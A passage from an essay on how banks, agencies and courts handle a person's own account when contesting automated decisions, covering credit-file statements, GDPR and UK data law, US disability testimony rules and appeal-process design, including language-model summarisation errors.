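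The example illustrates the proof's two steps. First, dividing the 100 applicants into two groups changes nothing if the bank still lends to everyone, because the same 18 people default. Second, the bank can reconsider each group separately. It keeps lending to the 60 but refuses the 40, because lending to them would cost 12 × 0.8, or 9.6, while refusing them costs 28 × 0.2, or 5.6. Since the bank changes its decision only where this lowers the expected cost, it can't expect to do worse than before.

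Taroni and colleagues repeat another proof, by the philosopher Paul Horwich, that new evidence never increases, on average, the expected distance between a probability and the true answer. If the true answer counts as 1 or 0, this distance is 2p(1 − p) for a probability p. In the example it falls from 0.295 to 0.276, so the bank knows more about its applicants even though it makes more wrong decisions.

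### When new evidence counts against people

These proofs concern the bank's costs, and its applicants may have different interests. The 28 people who lost their loans would have repaid them, and would have been better off if the bank had never learned the new fact. Schurz makes a similar point about bomb-building instructions, which may help each person who wants to use them, although people collectively would be safer if nobody had them.

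The decorator's bank faces the same problem if it asks every applicant about rent. Among people with his record, those without five years of on-time payments would fall from 0.55 to 0.41. This doesn't hurt anyone the bank had already refused. But someone who starts at 0.62 and can't show five years of on-time rent would fall to 0.48 and lose a loan. The bank could promise to use accounts only in people's favour. That would encourage candour, but the bank would give up some of the benefit that Good's proof describes.

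Taroni and colleagues quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who argued in 1985 that cost should be the only reason to exclude evidence from a trial. He conceded that English law did not then allow a defendant's bad character as evidence of guilt, and that his theory might have missed something. The paper's main example is a murder trial in Venice in which ignoring evidence hurt the defendant. The court relied on a DNA match between the victim and a necklace from the defendant's flat, although the laboratory might have contaminated the sample. It did not consider a fingermark in the victim's blood and shoe marks that did not match the defendant. Investigators had already done the tests, so using this evidence would have cost nothing.

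More evidence can also protect people from crude generalisations. In one of Schurz's examples, a woodworking factory needs someone physically strong. If the employer knows only that men are stronger on average, a very strong woman will have a worse chance of being hired. If the employer tests each applicant's strength, and strength is the only reason sex was relevant, knowing the applicant's sex adds nothing. The nurse could similarly argue that her time in the job matters only as a sign of steady work, and that her eleven years are a better sign. If she is right, the short tenure should no longer count against her once the bank has confirmed her career. But a short tenure may also mean that she is on probation, and her earlier career does not remove that risk.

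### Starting a review and changing the result

The bank rarely has all the evidence when it receives a person's account of themselves, so it has to decide whether to look further. Huang and Grote call the evidence needed to start a review the triggering standard, and the evidence needed to reverse the decision the overturn standard. They add that what counts as compelling evidence depends on the relevant practice or law.

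In one example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The prediction would change if he ate meat. This makes sense for most vegans, who may get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, he has to show that he probably belongs to the other 5 percent. His diagnosis is a good reason for the hospital to review his case. Before changing the result, the hospital would need to confirm the diagnosis and consider whether thalassemia might cause fatigue in some other way.

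A bank could use the odds calculation to apply the two standards. It could start a review if the claim, assuming it is true, would lift the applicant above the threshold. It would then reverse the refusal if the evidence it has after checking is enough. The decorator meets the triggering standard because a confirmed rent record would bring him to 0.71. Someone at 0.30 with the same rent record would reach only 0.46, so the bank could tell them that it will not contact their landlord because the answer would not change the decision.

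Checking a claim is worthwhile if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. On the figures above, 810 of 1,000 applicants like the decorator would claim a good rent record, and 465 of them would be telling the truth, assuming everyone with a good record claims it. If the bank believed all 810, it would earn only £11,250, because 315 of them would default. If it checked and lent only to the 465, it would earn £63,750 before paying for the checks. The difference is about £65 for each claim checked, which would easily cover a phone call but not a day's investigation. A longer investigation would be worthwhile for someone who needs a place in care, because they have much more at stake.

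These calculations depend on ratios that the bank might not know. It can estimate them for common claims by recording what applicants say and whether they repay. For an unusual claim, an officer has to guess. If she can't tell whether the ratio is 1 or 3, the calculation won't decide the case, but she can use it to find how large the ratio has to be. For the nurse, the officer only needs to conclude that long, steady careers are at least slightly more common among borrowers who repay than among those who don't.

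### Who has to prove what

Sometimes nobody can settle the facts, perhaps because the nurse's old hospital has closed and lost its files. Whoever has the burden of proof then loses. Huang and Grote observe that a person contesting a decision has to find the error in it, while developers have to show only that their model is reliable in general. But a bank that shows its model is right 95 percent of the time has not shown whether the nurse is among the other 5 percent.

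Robodebt shows the danger of putting the burden of proof on the wrong side. Recipients who disputed a debt often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that the department had the power to demand these documents itself. A lawyer quoted by LSJ, an Australian law journal, said many disadvantaged people would be unable to disprove a government claim, which would compound their disadvantage. The department should have had to prove the debts because it was claiming the money, had better access to the evidence, and had used a method it should have known was unreliable.

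American law on credit files takes the opposite approach to disputed entries. Under the U.S. Code (2017), the agency that keeps the file must delete or modify a disputed entry that it finds "cannot be verified", so the consumer doesn't have to prove that the entry is false. This rule would help Aisha if her bank's figure came from a credit file, but it wouldn't help the nurse, who wants the bank to consider a new fact.

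It would be reasonable for the nurse to prove her dates of employment, since she can get a letter from the hospital more easily than the bank can. Showing whether those dates affect her chances of repaying is harder. Freiesleben and colleagues would leave this to her as well, but she knows nothing about other borrowers, while the bank has thousands of their files. It would be fairer for her to provide the dates and a plausible reason why they matter, and for the bank then to accept the reason or say what is wrong with it.

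*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a similar division for applicants who test how a system responds to altered versions of their application. Suppose Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 where an employer requires 0.60, and changing only her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. This would give her "grounds for appeal, not automatic reversal". The employer would have to show a legitimate reason for the difference, and any failure to keep the necessary evidence would count against it.

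Stewart also studied 168 legal disputes about automated decisions. In the 120 that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about how the system worked succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. This doesn't prove that access to evidence wins cases, because strong cases may be more likely to get access, lawyers may turn away clients who have no evidence, and a single researcher classified all the cases. But the result fits the concern in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) that opaque systems are especially hard to challenge when the individual has to prove that something went wrong.

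### If only refused applicants send evidence

Applicants who got their loans have no reason to send the bank more information. Accounts will therefore correct some wrongful refusals but hardly any loans that the bank should not have made. This need not make the bank's decisions worse, because each refused applicant still has to get above the threshold. If the decorator's bank checked rent records and approved the 465 people, 135 of them would default. A manager who looked only at defaults might conclude that the appeals had failed, although they would have earned the bank £63,750 before the cost of checking.

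A more serious problem is that applicants choose what to show. Suppose the decorator could also show whether he was overdrawn last year, and that this evidence is independent of the rent record and carries the same weight. He sends only his landlord's letter. If the bank ignores his silence about the overdraft, it puts him at 0.71 and lends. But if he was overdrawn, the two facts together put him at 0.58 and the bank should refuse, so the letter misleads the bank even though everything in it is true.

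*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) studies this problem with a model in which people can hide facts but not invent them. It considers "truthful" rules, under which nobody can get a better decision by leaving something out. Under such a rule, the decorator's bank would have to treat silence about overdrafts no more favourably than an admitted overdraft. That would stop him gaining from silence but, as with certificates from former employers, it would penalise people who can't get the proof. The bank could ask everyone who appeals for the same few documents and make exceptions for people who explain why they can't supply one.

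Courts can also rely on the other side to present what a litigant leaves out. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes an earlier model in which a jury that hears evidence from both litigants reaches the decision it would have made with full information. When the nurse appeals, only the bank could look for facts against her, and it also decides the appeal. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that applicants who contest a refusal are good risks, and that both sides therefore want the same outcome. They leave open who should supply the evidence, and who should mediate, when that assumption is false.

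The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor guide to how often the bank is wrong. It depends on who appeals and what they can prove, and it leaves out mistaken approvals. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests estimating a system's errors by reviewing a set of cases more intensively. The bank could choose approved and refused applicants at random, ask all of them for the same facts and verify the answers. It would then learn how often those facts would change its decisions in either direction. To find out whether the changes were right, it would have to lend to some of the people it would normally refuse and see if they repaid.

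## What does the law require decision-makers to do with a person's account?

Whether the law allows a bank to file the nurse's letter unread depends on where she lives, how much of the decision a machine made, and whether the decision-maker is a company or a public authority. The mildest rules only require an organisation to attach a person's account to the record. Others require somebody to consider it, and a few require an answer with reasons. For some facts, rules on data accuracy can go further and require the organisation to correct the record.

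### Attaching a statement to the file

Americans have been able to attach a statement to their credit files since 1971. Under govinfo's *Title 15*, the official text of the law, a consumer must first notify the credit reporting agency that she disputes an entry. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It must forward her information to whoever supplied the entry, usually a lender, and must "review and consider all relevant information" that she submits. If the investigation does not resolve the dispute, she may file "a brief statement setting forth the nature of the dispute". The agency can limit her to 100 words if it helps her write the statement.

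Later reports containing the entry must note that she disputes it and include either her statement or "a clear and accurate codification or summary thereof", unless the agency has reasonable grounds to think the statement frivolous or irrelevant. Because the agency may codify the statement, a lender may see a code instead of her words.

Under the same law, an agency that dismisses a consumer's dispute as frivolous must tell her why. If it instead investigates and sides with the lender, it must report the result and, if she asks, describe its procedure, but it need not explain why her evidence failed to persuade it.

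Agencies have not always considered the evidence either. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, took action against Equifax, one of the largest agencies. A lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center said the case was about Equifax accepting creditors' responses "without any review or consideration of the consumer's side of the story".

In the UK, section 159 of the *Consumer Credit Act 1974* lets people add a "notice of correction" of up to 200 words to their credit file. Someone who thinks an entry is wrong and likely to harm them must first ask the credit reference agency to remove or amend it. If the agency does not remove it, they can send the notice. The agency must then include a copy whenever it supplies information "included in or based on that entry". Read literally, this covers a score calculated from the entry. An agency that considers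 the notice incorrect, defamatory, frivolous or otherwise unsuitable can ask the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, to rule on it.

The Act covers entries that a person considers incorrect, but agencies also let people explain correct ones. Experian's *Notice of correction* suggests describing the illness, job loss or break-up behind a run of missed payments. TransUnion's *Notice of Correction* limits the notice to accurate information and offers a separate notice of dispute for errors. It also forbids people to blame anyone in the notice, which could make a divorce hard to explain.

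This practice suits the nurse's case better than the statute does, because nothing in her record is false. But a British credit report covers things like addresses, loans and court judgments, not how long someone has been in a job. The bank got "less than one year" from its own form, so her credit file has no entry about it that she could explain in a notice.

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, does apply to the bank's own form. It gives people the right to have incomplete data about them completed, "including by means of providing a supplementary statement", and the UK kept this right after leaving the EU. Whether data are incomplete depends on what an organisation uses them for. The nurse could argue that a record meant to show how steady her income is is incomplete if it starts only two months ago. The bank could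 reply that the form asks only about her current job, so her entry is complete.

If the bank refuses her request, Article 12 requires it to tell her why within a month. But if it adds her statement to the file and never looks at it again, Article 16 does not require it to explain anything. So the bank might find it easier to accept the statement than to argue about it.

### What automated scoring does with a statement

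A statement attached to a credit file usually has no effect on the credit score, as Experian and TransUnion both tell British consumers. Equifax's *Understanding your credit information and how lenders use it* shows why with an invented scorecard. Everyone starts with 200 points. Three years on the electoral register adds 40, and one or two accounts with missed payments subtract 30. An applicant with that record scores 210, and lenders would typically refuse anyone below 230. If she missed the payments while in hospital and a notice on her file explains this, she still scores 210, because the scorecard has no line for explanations.

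In the United States, disputing a debt can temporarily affect a consumer's credit score, but a statement the consumer adds afterwards does not. According to the CFPB's *If I dispute a debt, how does that show up*, an agency generally leaves a disputed debt out of its calculations until it has finished investigating. If the debt stays on the file, it counts towards the score again, and lenders "may consider" it along with the consumer's statement. An unchecked objection may therefore help a score more than a carefully written statement. However, disputing a debt can also make it harder to borrow, since some lenders will not lend during an investigation.

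A British notice may have more influence because it seems to bring a person into the process. Debt Camel, a debt advice website, says a notice slows an application because someone has to check it manually instead of letting a computer decide. TransUnion says the lender will need to read the notice, and Creditsafe's *What is a notice of correction* says the Guide to Credit Scoring, an industry document, obliges lenders to do so.

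Section 159 places duties on the agency and none on the lender, so the lender's duty to read the notice appears to come from industry practice. These sources describe what lenders are supposed to do, but not how often they do it or how many refusals they reverse. Debt Camel advises that a notice "can't do any harm, but it may not do much good".

### Hearing someone about an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person obtain human intervention, "express his or her point of view" and contest the decision. The Article does not specify what the company must do with that point of view.

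Lenders often buy scores from other companies, which used to make it unclear who owed people these rights. The EU's Court of Justice settled part of this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a woman, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

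The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could be left unprotected because the agency claims to decide nothing and the lender can't explain the score. After this ruling, the nurse might be entitled to put her case to a scoring agency as well as to the bank. She would gain little if the agency held no information about her employment and had no reason to add any.

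In February 2025, the court explained what people need to know before they can usefully express a view. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

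The court reasoned that people cannot properly express a view on a decision, or contest it, without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling strengthens the right to be heard, but it concerns the explanation people receive before they give their account. Dun & Bradstreet could provide the full explanation the court described without responding to anything the customer later said.

The GDPR restricts only decisions made by a machine alone, so it leaves out many loan decisions because an officer may have taken part. A newer EU law on consumer credit, Directive 2023/2225, largely closes this gap for ordinary loans, and member states must apply it from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves any automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The Directive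 does not expressly require the lender to reply to each point she makes.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would make it easier for companies to automate decisions, but people would keep the right to express their point of view. Any change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, and the current text applies until then.

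### Making representations in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Companies can now automate most significant decisions without a special justification, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the company to give the person information about the decision, "enable the data subject to make representations" about it, let her obtain human intervention and let her contest the result.

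The usual legal term for putting one's side of the case is "making representations". *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, explains that people must be able to give their point of view and supply "any additional information you may have missed". The nurse's eleven years of work would count as such information.

In draft guidance published on 31 March 2026, the ICO says human reviewers should consider what the person adds as well as the data the system used, and should have the authority to change the decision. The ICO generally uses "must" for what the law requires and "should" for what it expects organisations to do to comply. It uses "should" for considering what the person adds, though this wording is not final.

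The organisation has to act on a request within a month, or up to three months if the case is complex. It should also record how the reviewer reached a conclusion. The ICO requires a detailed explanation of the original decision, but it does not tell organisations to send the person the record of the review or to say which of her claims they accepted. A bank could apparently comply by explaining its refusal, having an officer read the nurse's letter, and writing that it had reviewed the case and not changed its decision.

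The safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Oddly, this means that someone with a notice of correction on her credit file has no right under Article 22C to make representations about the decision if an officer reads the notice and could really change the outcome. If the officer only glances at the notice and confirms the score, the decision probably still counts as solely automated and she keeps that right.

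Letting people write freely can also trigger the stricter conditions. If the nurse mentions an illness in her letter and the bank gives the letter to a model that decides alone, the decision would rest partly on health data. Article 22B allows this only in limited circumstances, for example if she has given explicit consent to the use of all the data involved. The bank could avoid this by having a person read the letters and make the decision.

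Under a parallel set of rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the police need not provide suspects with the safeguards, including the chance to give their own account, if an exemption is required for reasons such as protecting an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable, but the suspect has no opportunity to tell the reviewer anything.

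### What a missed review was worth

A British complaint from before Article 22C took effect suggests what can happen to a bank that ignores the right to a review. In *DRN-5826587*, a 2025 decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, Mr O had asked NatWest to add £45,000 to his mortgage of about £240,000. He failed the bank's credit scoring. NatWest told him it could not proceed with his application but that he could reapply in three to six months. It could not tell the ombudsman why he had failed.

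The ombudsman relied on guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office suggesting that Mr O could have asked for a manual reassessment. But she thought NatWest would most likely have refused him anyway, because he wanted to increase a recent mortgage by almost a fifth and his credit card debt seemed to have more than doubled. So she did not make NatWest cover the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere, which he put at more than £13,000. She still awarded him £500 for distress and inconvenience, because a proper review would have reassured him and probably given him a better explanation.

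So Mr O received compensation over a review that would probably not have changed the result. This suggests that people can have a claim to be considered even when considering them does not make decisions more accurate. But the ombudsman decides individual complaints by what is fair and reasonable, and this decision does not bind a court. She also accepted that NatWest could keep the details of its scoring from Mr O, as long as it could justify the refusal to her.

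American lenders have a narrower duty to hear applicants, but it applies whether or not a machine makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders that take credit history into account must, if an applicant asks, consider information tending to show that this history "does not accurately reflect the applicant's creditworthiness". A borrower who missed payments while in hospital could use this rule with the lender, without going through a credit agency. The rule would be less useful to the nurse, whose complaint is about how the bank treats her employment. The regulation also entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, but these need not address what the applicants said.

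### When an authority has to answer

Public authorities that apply EU law generally have greater duties to people than a private lender does. The leading case, *M.M.*, came from Ireland in 2012. Ireland had refused a Rwandan man asylum, and he then applied for subsidiary protection, a separate status for people who face serious harm at home. The authorities had heard him during the asylum procedure and did not think they had to hear him again.

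The Court of Justice held that he had a right to be heard in the second procedure too. People must be able to make their views known effectively before an authority makes a decision that could harm their interests. The authority must then pay "due attention" to what they say, examine the case carefully and impartially, and give "a detailed statement of reasons". The reasons must be specific enough for the person to understand why the authority rejected the application.

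If the nurse were applying to a public authority covered by this rule, the authority would have to hear her before refusing her and explain the refusal in light of her case. A letter it could have written before reading her account would not be enough. But the court did not require a separate reply to every sentence an applicant writes, or give the man a right to comment on a draft of the decision.

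The court also limited the right in *G. and R.* (2013), a case about two men in immigration detention in the Netherlands. It held that a failure to hear someone invalidates a decision only if the outcome might otherwise have been different. Mr O would probably have failed that test, since the ombudsman thought he would have been refused anyway.

### Specific, clear and convincing reasons

American disability benefits law defines the duty to answer more exactly. Claimants often say that pain or exhaustion stops them working, which no scan can confirm. Under federal law, such statements "shall not alone be conclusive evidence of disability". Claimants who are refused can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who decides benefit cases, and can later appeal to the federal courts.

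The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has developed a two-step rule for these claimants' testimony:

1. The claimant needs medical evidence of a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause some degree of the symptom. She does not have to show that it could cause symptoms as severe as she describes.
2. If she has this evidence and nothing suggests that she is faking, the judge can reject her testimony about severity only for "specific, clear and convincing reasons".

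Suppose a woman with a damaged disc in her back says she can sit for only twenty minutes at a time. The judge can't reject this solely because her scans look mild. But he could cite her statement to her doctor in March that she had driven for four hours without a break. She then knows which claim he rejects and on what evidence, so she can dispute that evidence, perhaps by showing that her husband drove.

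In *Brown-Hunter v. Colvin* (2015), a judge found a claimant's testimony less than credible and then summarised the medical evidence. The Ninth Circuit held that this was a legal error because he had not identified which statements he disbelieved or what undermined them. The court could not search the file and supply the missing reasons itself. It sent the case back for another decision.

Sometimes the court goes further and treats the testimony as true. It can do this if the file is complete, the judge gave no adequate reason for rejecting the testimony, and the claimant would clearly qualify as disabled if her testimony were true. In *Garrison v. Colvin* (2014), it ordered the agency to pay benefits on this basis. The court can still send a case back if it seriously doubts that the claimant is disabled, as it did with Brown-Hunter's.

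Under this remedy, the judge does not have to believe the claimant, but her account may prevail if he rejects it without a good reason. The rule works partly because a court can read the judge's decision and check it against the file. It would be harder to enforce if an agency based its refusals on a score and kept no record of how it had treated each claim.

The Social Security Administration, which runs these benefits, has argued for a weaker standard. Under federal law, its findings of fact are conclusive if "substantial evidence" supports them, and the Supreme Court has described this as "more than a mere scintilla". Requiring clear and convincing reasons seems to demand much more. A reviewing court may also be tempted to judge the claimant's honesty itself, although only the administrative law judge heard her speak. The Ninth Circuit rejected the government's argument in *Garrison* and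 again in *Burrell v. Colvin* later that year.

The rule is also stricter than those elsewhere in the country. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, traditionally overturns a judge's view of a claimant's credibility only if it is "patently wrong". Two people with the same injury and testimony could therefore get different results because one lives in Los Angeles and the other in Chicago. Critics of the rule on treating testimony as true add that, because an official wrote a poor decision, someone who isn't disabled may get benefits.

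The Ninth Circuit later partly answered these objections in *Smartt v. Kijakazi* (2022), where it explained that a judge's reasoning must be "clear enough that it has the power to convince", whether or not it convinces the court itself. On this reading, the rule is mainly about how judges explain their decisions. A judge can still disbelieve a claimant, but must write down why in terms that the claimant and a court can follow.

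### Changing the record

Article 16 of the GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. In *Deldits* (2025), the Court of Justice applied this right to gender identity. An Iranian man had received refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of his transgender identity, supported by medical certificates, but the asylum authority registered him as female. When he asked it to correct the entry, it refused because he had not proved that he had undergone gender reassignment surgery.

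The court held that the accuracy of an entry depends on the purpose for which an authority collected it. If Hungary recorded gender in order to identify the man, the entry should refer to his "lived gender identity", not the one assigned to him at birth. Hungary's lack of a legal procedure for recognising a change of gender did not excuse the error.

Even so, the authority could ask the man for relevant and sufficient evidence that the entry was wrong, as long as it did not demand surgery. The ruling comes close to the moral view that people should decide their own identity, but it treats what they say as a claim about accuracy that an authority may ask them to support.

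If the bank records time in the current job as a sign of steady income, the nurse could try to argue by the same reasoning that "less than one year" is inaccurate for that purpose. This would extend *Deldits* considerably, because her entry correctly answers the question on the form and only the bank's inference is doubtful.

*Nowak* (2017), an earlier case about a trainee accountant, also counts against the nurse. The court held that wrong answers in an exam script are not inaccurate data, because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. The nurse has a better argument that her record is incomplete, but that would only let her add a supplementary statement.

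For disputed debts, too, the law may let a person add a note to their file when it will not order a correction. The ICO's *Credit* gives the example of a customer who refuses to pay for a month in which his broadband did not work, and whose credit file then shows a debt. The ICO cannot decide whether he owes the money and will not investigate "a complaint based on opinion alone". It suggests that he add a notice of correction until a court, an ombudsman or the company agrees with him. In another example, a lender stops pursuing a borrower who has lost his job but leaves the default on his file. The ICO thinks keeping the record is likely to be lawful, because he did default.

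### What no rule requires

The nurse most needs a rule that requires her bank to give reasons for rejecting what she says, but none of these rules clearly does. The ones that require such reasons do not cover her bank.

| Rule | Does it cover the bank's refusal? | Must someone consider her account? | Must they give reasons for rejecting it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statement of dispute | Only through her credit file | The agency must; the lender may | No |
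| UK notice of correction | Only through her credit file | By industry practice | No |
| GDPR supplementary statement | Yes | No | Only for refusing to add it |
| GDPR Article 22 and UK Article 22C | If a machine decided alone | Yes, on review | Not expressly |
| EU consumer credit directive | If it involved automated processing | Yes, on review | Not expressly |
| EU right to be heard | No | Yes | Yes |
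| Ninth Circuit rule on symptoms | No | Yes | Yes |

The law does not expressly require lenders to say why they reject someone's evidence, which leaves some room for argument. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice required an explanation of the automated decision because the right to express a view would otherwise be of little use. A lawyer could argue that the right is just as useless if a lender may reject someone's evidence without giving a reason. The court has not gone that far, and lenders would reply that legislators could have written such a duty into the text if they had wanted one.

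All of these rules let a decision-maker override a person's account for a good reason, and none requires a lender to believe what an applicant says about her own prospects. Nor do they require a bank to count how many applicants mention the same missing fact, or to change its form when hundreds do. The closest thing to such a requirement is the ICO's advice that organisations look for faults in a system if reviewers regularly reverse its decisions. But if a reviewer read the nurse's letter, agreed that her career was steady and still upheld the refusal because the score was too low, her case would not count as a reversal.

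The UK government could add a duty to answer without a new Act of Parliament. Article 22D of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets ministers require further safeguards through regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. But these regulations would cover only decisions without meaningful human involvement, so a bank could still avoid the duty by having an officer make the decision.

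## How could an appeal process take in an account and answer it?

Suppose the nurse's bank decides to answer her letter, although no law clearly requires it to. Someone has to collect her account, split it into separate claims, match each claim to her record, check the ones that matter, reconsider the decision and write back. Her account can get lost or distorted at any of these steps. Researchers have built systems that handle some of the steps, but mostly for teaching or for recommending things to read, where much less depends on the result.

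### Getting people to speak up

Most people never appeal against a refusal. When Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that mainly cover older Americans, refused treatment requests in 2023, patients and doctors appealed only about 12 percent of the refusals, according to the health policy organisation KFF. The insurers fully or partly reversed about 82 percent of the refusals that were appealed. The cases that nobody appealed were probably weaker on average, but many of those patients might have won too.

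People may not appeal even when they get a good explanation. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research on people applying for public services in the United States and India. Applicants needed to know the reason for a refusal, but those from marginalised communities often could not act on it, for example because they were afraid or had no access to legal knowledge.

The bank could avoid some of these problems by asking for accounts earlier. Lyons, Velloso and Miller suggest in *Challenging decisions made by algorithm* that fewer people would need to appeal if they could check and correct the information a system had used. The bank could show the nurse the record before deciding and ask her what is missing from it. It could also phone applicants who, like her, fall just short of the threshold, without waiting for them to complain.

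A telephone call would also help people who write poorly. Others may need help working out what to say. Huang and Grote propose giving them case workers who know the system and earlier disputes. For instance, a case worker who heard about Kyle Behm's bipolar disorder and his good reports from past jobs could suggest finding out how much the personality test had affected his rejection. A case worker on the bank's staff might feel pressure to discourage appeals, so an independent debt adviser might be a better choice.

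A chatbot could interview people more cheaply. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned each applicant to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, and their transcripts contained more information relevant to hiring. Of the applicants given a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. But about 5 percent of those who got the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and about 7 percent had technical problems.

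These applicants answered a recruiter's standard questions, but a refused borrower may need to raise something the bank didn't ask about. The bank could end each interview with an open question about what the form leaves out. It would still need to offer a human interviewer to anyone who wanted one.

### From a letter to a list of claims

The nurse's letter might make five claims: she has worked for eleven years without a break, her new contract is permanent, she moved for better pay, she is careful with money, and she will repay the loan. Once these claims are listed, the bank can deal with each in turn and ignore how well she writes. A language model could produce the list in seconds, but it might drop a claim or invent one.

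Elham Asgari and colleagues measured both kinds of error in 2025 by asking clinicians to check medical notes that a language model had written from transcripts of consultations. About 1.5 percent of the sentences in the notes had no basis in the transcript, and the clinicians judged 44 percent of these inventions serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The model also wrongly left out about 3.5 percent of the sentences in the transcripts.

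The chance of dropping at least one claim from a letter is higher than these rates, because a letter usually contains several claims. If a model dropped each claim with a probability of 0.035, independently of the others, it would have a 1 − 0.965¹⁰, or about 30 percent, chance of dropping at least one of ten. Newer models may do better, and a letter is easier to follow than a conversation. The bank would still have to plan for missing claims, because the model could drop the one about the eleven years.

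Errors may also affect some people more than others. In 2025, Sam Rickman had language models summarise the care records of 617 older people in England, first as written and then with each person's gender swapped. Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled" and "unable" more often when the record described a man. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this bias. Both models are now old, but an official who read only Gemma's summaries might have given women less care than men with identical needs.

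The simplest remedy is to send the list to the applicant before anyone uses it. The nurse would see five short sentences, each beside the passage it came from, and could correct them or add another. Some people will approve the list without reading it, so the officer who decides the case should also have the original letter. A member of staff could go through the list by telephone with anyone who has difficulty reading.

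### Matching and checking

Next, someone has to compare the list with the record. An officer who thinks "eleven years" contradicts "less than one year" might accuse the nurse of lying. Or he might "correct" the entry, and the model would then put her at 80 percent and approve the loan based on a false record. The bank could prevent this by recording an employer, a start date and an end date for every claim about work.

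Software can wrongly match a vaguer claim to data the bank already has. It might match "careful with money" to the balance of her current account, when she meant that she has never missed a rent payment. The bank then has to ask her what she meant, because neither the letter nor the record contains the answer.

The bank need only check claims that could change the decision, which here are the eleven years and the permanent contract. It could ask the nurse's old hospital for her dates and ask her for a copy of the contract. If the hospital doesn't reply, the bank could accept old payslips. If she has none, it should record the claim as unconfirmed rather than false.

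Checking can also expose things she would rather keep private. If the bank writes to her old hospital, her former manager may learn that she is trying to borrow money, so the bank should let her request the letter herself. One employee could check the documents and pass on only the result, such as "dates confirmed", to the officer who decides. The bank could then delete the copies, along with anything she sent that it did not need.

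### Keeping both views

Checking will not settle every disagreement. The bank may still see a recent move as a risk while the nurse sees it as a promotion. Designers of teaching software have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. Their programs often keep an estimate of what each student knows, called a learner model, and use it to choose exercises. The student may think the estimate is wrong.

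Bull, Pain and Brna (1995), in *Mr Collins*, describe a learner model that the student and the program build together. They wanted to make the model more accurate and get students to reflect on what they knew, and they expected students to be less suspicious of a model they had helped build. The students were learning where to place pronouns in European Portuguese. According to Bull (1997), in *Collaborative Student Modelling in Foreign Language Learning*, this involved only twelve rules, although students still made many kinds of mistakes.

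The program Mr Collins stored one figure for what it inferred from a student's answers and another for how confident the student was. Bull and Vatrapu explain in *Negotiated Learner Models for Today* that the program started a discussion if the figures diverged, and the student could start one at any time. Both sides could make the same moves, such as asking for an explanation, justifying a view or accepting a compromise. If they still disagreed, the program kept both views.

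The bank could do the same by storing "income may be insecure" and "steady career, moved for promotion" together, with the evidence for each. The next officer to open the file would see that the matter was disputed. But the bank has to lend the money or refuse, whereas a tutoring program can keep two views indefinitely and set another exercise.

Later programs settle disagreements in different ways. In xOLM, the student's challenge succeeds if the dispute remains unresolved. A bank could hardly adopt that rule, because anyone could get a loan by refusing to back down. In Flexi-OLM and EER-Tutor, students must prove themselves by answering more questions. A bank's closest equivalent is a small first loan, but the nurse would still not get the loan she asked for.

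A third approach, from *Evidence-based Approach to Interacting with Open Student Models*, leaves unresolved disputes to a teacher. The paper describes how an unsupported claim can develop into an argument with evidence. Teachers had mixed reactions to considering claims without evidence, but thought such claims could be a useful start to a conversation.

Bull and Vatrapu describe the Next-TELL project, in which a student disputes her rating for using mathematics in English and offers a spreadsheet adding up the cost of a holiday as evidence. The teacher might reply that the spreadsheet counts for less than a marked essay, that newer work has superseded it, or that it makes little difference when combined with the other evidence. Any of these replies would answer the student, because the teacher would be acknowledging her evidence and explaining what was done with it.

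Tests of these programs have been small. Kerly and Bull (2008), in *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, studied 25 British children aged ten and eleven who used a program called CALMsystem for two hours in total. It kept a score between 0 and 1 for each of six science topics, and updated the score after each question:

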